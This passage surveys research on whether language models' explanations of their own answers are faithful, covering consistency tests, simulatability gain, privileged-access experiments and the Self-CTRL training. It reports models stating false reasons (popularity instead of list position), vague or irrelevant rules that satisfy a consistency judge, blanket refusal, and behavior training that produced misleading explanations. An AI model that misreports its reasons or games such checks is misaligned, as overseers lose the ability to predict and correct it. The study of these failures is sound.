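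The explanations used as training targets may also encourage the model to invent results. A report might state that renaming one parameter cuts an error to 7%. Supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for writing that exact figure, even though the experiment isn't in its input. After thousands of such reports, a model can learn that good explanations contain precise experimental results, even when it has no way of knowing them. A yes-or-no answer leaves much less room for invented detail.

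Follow-up questions drawn from a model's own explanation, as in EC-finetuning, limit what the model can learn because they test only the causes that the explanation names. In another CHIVE investigation, Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 tries, and its reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it only four times.

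A question writer working from that explanation would probably ask about other popular shows, not about the order of the list. If the writer did ask about the order, Claude-2 would have to answer "unknown", because the explanation doesn't mention it, and EC-finetuning probably discards such replies. Training could make the model's statements about popularity perfectly consistent without changing the influence of list position.

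Developers could add follow-up questions that don't depend on the explanation, for example by reordering lists or removing parts of the prompt. But no reader could work out the right answers from an explanation that omits the cause of the model's answer, so developers would have to run the model on the edited prompts and record its answers.

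## Does agreement show that an explanation is faithful?

Agreement between an explanation and a model's other answers is some evidence that the explanation reflects what produced the original answer. The evidence is weaker the more easily an unfaithful explanation could also have agreed.

Mayne and colleagues argue that if a model states its real criteria for a decision, a reader should be able to apply them to similar cases. They compare this with LIME and SHAP, older methods that explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behavior near a given input. Researchers trust the simple model if it predicts what the complicated one does.

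The argument is that faithful explanations should predict well, but testing for faithfulness means inferring it from good predictions. Suppose an explanation has a 50% chance of being faithful, and faithful explanations predict a related answer correctly 90% of the time. If unfaithful explanations are right 80% of the time, a correct prediction raises the chance of faithfulness only to 53%. If they are right 30% of the time, it raises the chance to 75%. Yes-or-no answers are often easy to guess, so unfaithful explanations commonly predict almost as well as faithful ones. This is why simulatability gain subtracts what a simulator can predict without the explanation.

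A wrong prediction doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, either. A model might answer the sparrow question by applying the rule that all birds can fly, but answer the penguin question by recalling a fact about penguins. "All birds can fly" would then correctly explain the first answer even though it wrongly predicts the second. Treating a wrong prediction as proof of unfaithfulness assumes that the model decides related cases in the same way, which it doesn't always do. Karvonen and colleagues filter out behaviors that shift for no apparent reason, such as a story's hero changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a minor edit to the prompt.

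### Agreeing by saying little

In early versions of *Self-CTRL*, models rewarded for consistency often ended up reporting that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. That description may have been true by the model's own idea of safety, but readers can't tell from it which requests the model will refuse, and a lenient judge can reconcile it with almost any response.

The researchers sorted overlapping principles into ten separate categories, so that one general sentence could no longer cover them all. They asked for concrete, testable criteria instead of an open-ended principle. They also replaced a single judge with the jury of eight, because one judge could read a vague rule according to its own idea of safety.

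Explanation training then produced rules that were specific but irrelevant, as in the university admissions example. In another case, a user asks the assistant to settle a family argument about holiday plans and declare that no further objections are allowed. The trained model helps, and its stated rule for requests about human control over AI bans things like instructions for hacking credit card systems.

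Such a rule can still help readers predict what the model will do. A reader who sees only extreme harms on the list can infer that the model will agree to anything milder, which may be part of why explanation training raised simulatability so much. But the rule doesn't explain why the model agreed to settle the family argument.

Blanket refusal is a different problem, because the model is useless even though its explanation is accurate. Better explanations can't fix that, so *Self-CTRL* needed a separate reward for engaging with requests.

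### What varied and borderline questions add

Generality measures how varied the questions are that an explanation lets a reader answer, so it helps identify explanations that are too narrow. "Sparrows can fly" perfectly predicts the answers to ten rewordings of the sparrow question, but its generality is low because the questions are nearly identical. Generality doesn't identify blanket refusal, because "I refuse every request" lets a reader predict the response to very different requests. It can also fail to identify "be safe" as a poor explanation if the simulator applies its own definition of safety instead of returning "cannot tell".

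Testing on borderline requests makes it easier to tell vague rules from precise ones. Suppose a model refuses only two of 100 test requests. A reader who learns nothing from the rule "be safe" can predict compliance every time and be right 98% of the time, so a precise rule that identifies both refusals can improve on this by only two points. If the model refuses half the requests, predicting compliance every time is right only 50% of the time, while a precise rule that identifies every refusal still scores 100%.

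For its 400 borderline requests, *Self-CTRL* asked Gemini for a set on which always refusing or always complying would be wrong about half the time. One request is for a proposal to monitor public spaces with cameras to deter petty crime. Mayne and colleagues take a similar precaution by including follow-up questions with different correct answers.

### Predicting an answer without naming its cause

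An explanation that names the wrong cause can still agree with most of a model's answers, even when the follow-up questions are varied and borderline. A model might diagnose heart disease from age group alone, changing its answer whenever the age group changes, but cite chest pain as its reason. Suppose that in 100 pairs of patients, both age group and chest pain differ in 70, only age group differs in 10, only chest pain differs in 10, and neither differs in 10. A reader who believes the explanation will correctly predict whether the diagnosis changes in 80 pairs (the 70 where both differ and the 10 where neither does), even though chest pain has no effect on the model's answers.

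Only the 20 pairs in which one feature changes without the other reveal the mistake. Follow-up questions from real data may contain few such pairs, because features of real patients tend to be correlated. Mayne and colleagues chose real data because changing one feature at a time misses the effects of combinations, and artificial edits can produce medically inconsistent patients. But a controlled edit, such as the renamed parameters in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, is better evidence of what caused an answer.

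Agreement is also harder to interpret when training changes the model's answers. After EC-finetuning on the chopsticks example, a model might say that pigs can use chopsticks because omnivores can. If it learned to apply that rule, training has made a bad explanation faithful by changing how the model answers. But it may have only memorized the answer and the reason together. Its answer about pigs would be the same either way, so a tester would have to ask about omnivores that weren't in the training data, such as raccoons.

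### Explanations from the model and from other models

The best evidence that ordinary self-explanations contain real information comes from Mayne and colleagues. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in 1990s America. Self-explanations raised the simulators' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The conclusion held with different sets of simulators and differently worded prompts, and when simulators read the model's reasoning instead of the explanation written for users.

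The averages include explanations that left all five simulators with the wrong prediction. These made up between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations for the ten models whose figures appear in the main paper. On the income question, these failures were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing their main reasons and weren't hiding a social bias. That seems reasonable for these tasks, where the models had no clear incentive to mislead, but the study doesn't test models that have such an incentive.

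Any sensible explanation might help a simulator, even one written by a different model. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The simulators came from neither family. The table shows the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) from each kind of explanation.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Reported advantage |
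|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

Self-explanations did better than another model's explanations in every family, and the differences are statistically significant but small. Another model's explanation provided 88–95% of the benefit, so most of it didn't depend on the model explaining itself. For a model like GPT-5.2, where simulators start with an error rate of about 27.5%, an advantage of 4.3 points in NSG raises accuracy by only about 1.2 points.

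Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged access, meaning information about itself that a model can use and an outside observer with the same evidence cannot. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a general objection to this kind of inference, which is that differences in training data or built-in tendencies could be enough to make a model better than another model at predicting itself. For example, a model whose training data links heart disease strongly to age will tend to weigh age heavily and to write about age when asked for reasons. A model with different training might write about cholesterol. The first explanation fits the first model's decision better, but that model didn't have to examine its decision to write it.

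This objection matters less for faithfulness than for privileged access. If age drove the diagnosis, it is correct to explain the diagnosis by age, however the model arrived at that explanation.

### The dispute over privileged access

A stricter test is to train two models on the same record of one model's behavior. The self-trained model learns to predict its own behavior, and the cross-trained model learns to predict the self-trained model's behavior. If the self-trained model predicts better on new questions, it may be using information that isn't in the record.

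*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which is also the study in which GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behavior, introduced this version of the test. Models had to predict properties of short answers they would give, without first reasoning in writing. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer that the second character of its response would be "u". Each model was trained on about 30,000 examples and then tested on types of prompt that weren't in its training data.

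Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. A difference in general ability can't explain an advantage in both directions. More training data didn't help much either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would answer and then extracts the requested property from that answer. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since a model can't compose a whole story internally before giving a one-word reply.

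In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a large advantage on planted hints. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether removing a hint would change Qwen's answer to an exam question, and what the new answer would be. They also trained both models to predict Qwen's output after the researchers replaced some of its internal activity with activity from another prompt.

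Karvonen and colleagues ran the test with the same two model families and found no advantage for models trained on their own behavior. They trained each model on 23,944 claims about how prompt edits would affect its own behavior, and on the same number of claims about the other model's. On well over 1,000 new claims about each model, the other model, trained on claims about it, did as well as the model trained on claims about itself.

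| Study | What the models predicted | Self-trained | Cross-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether "Are you sure?" would change Llama 70B's answer | 74.5% | 76.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint on Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
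| Li and colleagues | Effect of replacing internal activity in Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effect of varied prompt edits | No advantage | No advantage |

Karvonen and colleagues accurately cite Binder and colleagues as having found no privileged access in the hint setting, but the citation is easy to misread. Binder and colleagues found no advantage when models predicted whether a user's opinion or the question "Are you sure?" would sway them, but their main result, on short answers, was a clear advantage.

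Part of the disagreement may come from what the models have to do in each test. In the hint test by Li and colleagues, a model gets full marks only if it gives the exact answer Qwen would choose without the hint. Qwen can work that out by answering the question, but Llama often chooses a different answer and has to learn Qwen's choices from examples. This gives Qwen a real advantage, though it comes more from knowing what Qwen would answer than from knowing why. In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, both models read a conversation that already shows the behavior and only have to say whether a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs.

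Karvonen and colleagues offer two other explanations. Privileged access may be fragile, or models may need more training data to show it on such varied behavior, because they first have to learn how the target model generally behaves. The training method could also matter. Karvonen's team used low-rank adaptation at rank 64, and Guo and colleagues saw explanations follow a model's changing answers only at rank 96. But Binder's team trained Llama at rank 32 and found an advantage, so low rank can't be the whole reason.

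Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the advantage comes from similarity between the explaining model and the model being explained. They trained several models to describe Llama-3.1-8B's features, patterns of internal activity that respond to particular content, such as city names. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, while two close relatives scored 77.0 and 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' internal activity. The close relatives' scores suggest that the useful information isn't available only to the model itself.

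Resolving this dispute would not show whether explanations are faithful, because an outside observer can correctly identify why a model gave an answer, and a model with privileged access can still omit that information from its explanation.

### Does the explanation support its own answer?

Explanation consistency compares an explanation with answers to other questions, whereas Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, compare it with the answer it is supposed to explain. In their example, GPT-4 is asked to explain why a hotel review is genuine and, separately, why the same review is fake. Both explanations mention that the review uses a lot of positive language. Because this reason supports both answers, it can't explain why the model chose one over the other.

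They measure support by how much the explanation changes the model's confidence. For a question q, an answer a and an explanation e:

support = log[p(a | q, e) ÷ p(not a | q, e)] − log[p(a | q) ÷ p(not a | q)]

Suppose a model gives "genuine" a probability of 80% from the review alone and 90% after it also reads the explanation. The odds rise from 4 to 9, and the score is log(9/4), or about 0.81. If the probability instead falls to 70%, the score is about −0.54, so the explanation counts against the answer.

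Between 62% and 86% of explanations from Llama-2, Mistral and Yi-1.5 failed this test on hotel and product reviews. However, the measure heavily penalizes small drops in probability when a model is already confident. If the explanation lowers the answer's probability from 99.9% to 99%, the score is about −2.3, although the model still strongly favors that answer. Zhao and Daumé had first fine-tuned the models to classify the reviews well, so many of the initial probabilities may have been that high.

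An explanation can also pass this test and still predict the model's other answers poorly. GPT-4's explanation in the Casablanca example clearly supports its answer about the BLT, but it didn't predict the answer about pork belly. Zhao and Daumé treat support as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

### Do the answer and the explanation depend on the same words?

A different measure estimates how much each part of the input influences the answer and the explanation, then compares the estimates. Mayne and colleagues credit a version of it to Parcalabescu and Frank (2024). If removing the word "filthy" from a hotel review changes the model's rating but barely changes its explanation, the explanation probably leaves out something important.

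This measure gets closer to causes than explanation consistency does, because it tests what the answer depends on. But it doesn't check whether the explanation's claims are true. Suppose a planted hint determines a model's answer, but the model writes, "I ignored the hint." The answer and the explanation both depend on the hint, so they could match well even though the explanation is false. The activation-patching result from Guo and colleagues has the same limitation. It links an answer and an explanation inside the model, but only a separate comparison with the model's behavior can show that the explanation is true.

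### Does training on one measure improve the others?

Zhao and Daumé tested whether training a model to write explanations that better support its answers also makes those explanations more faithful. They generated 80 explanations for each review and ranked them by support. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Support scores rose by between 43.1% and 292.3%.

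To measure faithfulness, Zhao and Daumé trained a second model, the student, on the first model's answers and explanations. The student then predicted the first model's answers to new reviews without seeing any explanations. Students trained on the improved explanations did 1.5% to 9.7% better.

This result is encouraging, but it measures how useful the explanations are for teaching. The first model classified reviews accurately, so an explanation that pointed out real signs of a fake review would help a student match the model's answers, even if the model hadn't relied on those signs. Hong and Roth found a similar problem with chains of thought: a model's chain of thought helped simulators predict other models' answers almost as well as the answers of the model that wrote it.

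*Self-CTRL* shows that two measures can also diverge. The table lists its jury's scores alongside the NSG results. The jury's scores are on a scale from 0 to 1 and come from requests held out of training.

| What training changed | Jury's consistency score | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Behavior | 0.77 | −0.29 |

The jury scored behavior training not far below the other two. A developer who tracked only that score during training would not have seen that the behavior-trained model's explanations were misleading.
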